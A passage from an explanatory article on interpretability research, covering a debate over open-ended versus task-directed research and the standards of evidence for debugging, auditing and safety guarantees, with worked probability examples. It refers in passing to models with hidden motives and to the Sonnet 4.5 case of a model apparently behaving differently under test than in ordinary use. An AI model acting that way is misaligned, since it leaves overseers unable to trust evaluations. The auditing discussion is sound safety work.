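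Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied to Nanda and colleagues that the most important discoveries rarely begin with a plan for how they will be used. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would change, and that they would have done worse if they had considered only ideas likely to produce results within ten years. He also accused much of AI safety research of settling for small improvements, but later clarified that he mainly meant other parts of the field and considered pragmatic interpretability more principled.

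One commenter answered that small improvements account for the vast majority of the world's progress, and that many people sincerely expect them to reduce the risks from AI substantially. Another pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that created those risks. Ngo responded that deep learning took off when researchers stopped trying to understand cognition and pursued results that were easier to measure. He conceded that it is easy to make history fit a theory in hindsight.

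Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and want part of the field to continue it. They think too many researchers already prefer it, though they find this hard to judge. As a compromise, they suggest that researchers explore freely for a limited time, ideally two weeks, and then look for a task that shows whether they have found anything. They acknowledge that Lindsey's team at Anthropic has been unusually successful with a looser approach, often using a practical task only as a final check.

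The Sonnet 4.5 case arguably supports both sides. The method that worked was very simple, but it relied on the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activations. Researchers developed that idea largely by studying models for their own sake.

### Standards for debugging, auditing and guarantees

In debugging, an explanation succeeds if the change it suggests removes the fault from new programs and causes few new ones. An explanation of the `<=` mistake could leave out nearly everything else in the network and still succeed. The new programs should differ from the ones the researchers studied, or the fix may be as fragile as the one for the web agent.

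An auditor is looking for problems that nobody has described yet, so what a method misses matters more. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden motive, and uses a tool that finds such motives 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the tool finds nothing, the probability becomes

(0.1 × 0.85) / (0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9) ≈ 0.086

or 8.6%, so the auditor has learned very little. If the tool does find something that other evidence confirms, the auditor has learned a great deal. Researchers can measure how often such a tool succeeds by testing it on models with planted problems, and should check that it adds something to what a careful reader of the transcripts would notice.

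A safety guarantee is a claim about all the cases that nobody has examined. Testing can support only a limited version of it. If a model writes n randomly chosen programs without a serious failure, its failure rate is, with 95% confidence, below about

3 / n

For 3,000 programs, that is 0.1%. A model that writes a million programs a day could still produce up to 1,000 serious failures in that time. The calculation also holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, which the Sonnet 4.5 case calls into question.

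Explaining the model's internals could in principle remove the need for that assumption, but the explanation would have to cover anything that might cause a failure, including features that were inactive in every test. Partial explanations cannot do this, though they can be useful for debugging. In Nanda's view, it is narrow to think of interpretability as a way to reverse-engineer a model so completely that people could be sure it contains no deception. A user who needs certainty about the temperature program can more easily verify the program than explain the model that wrote it.
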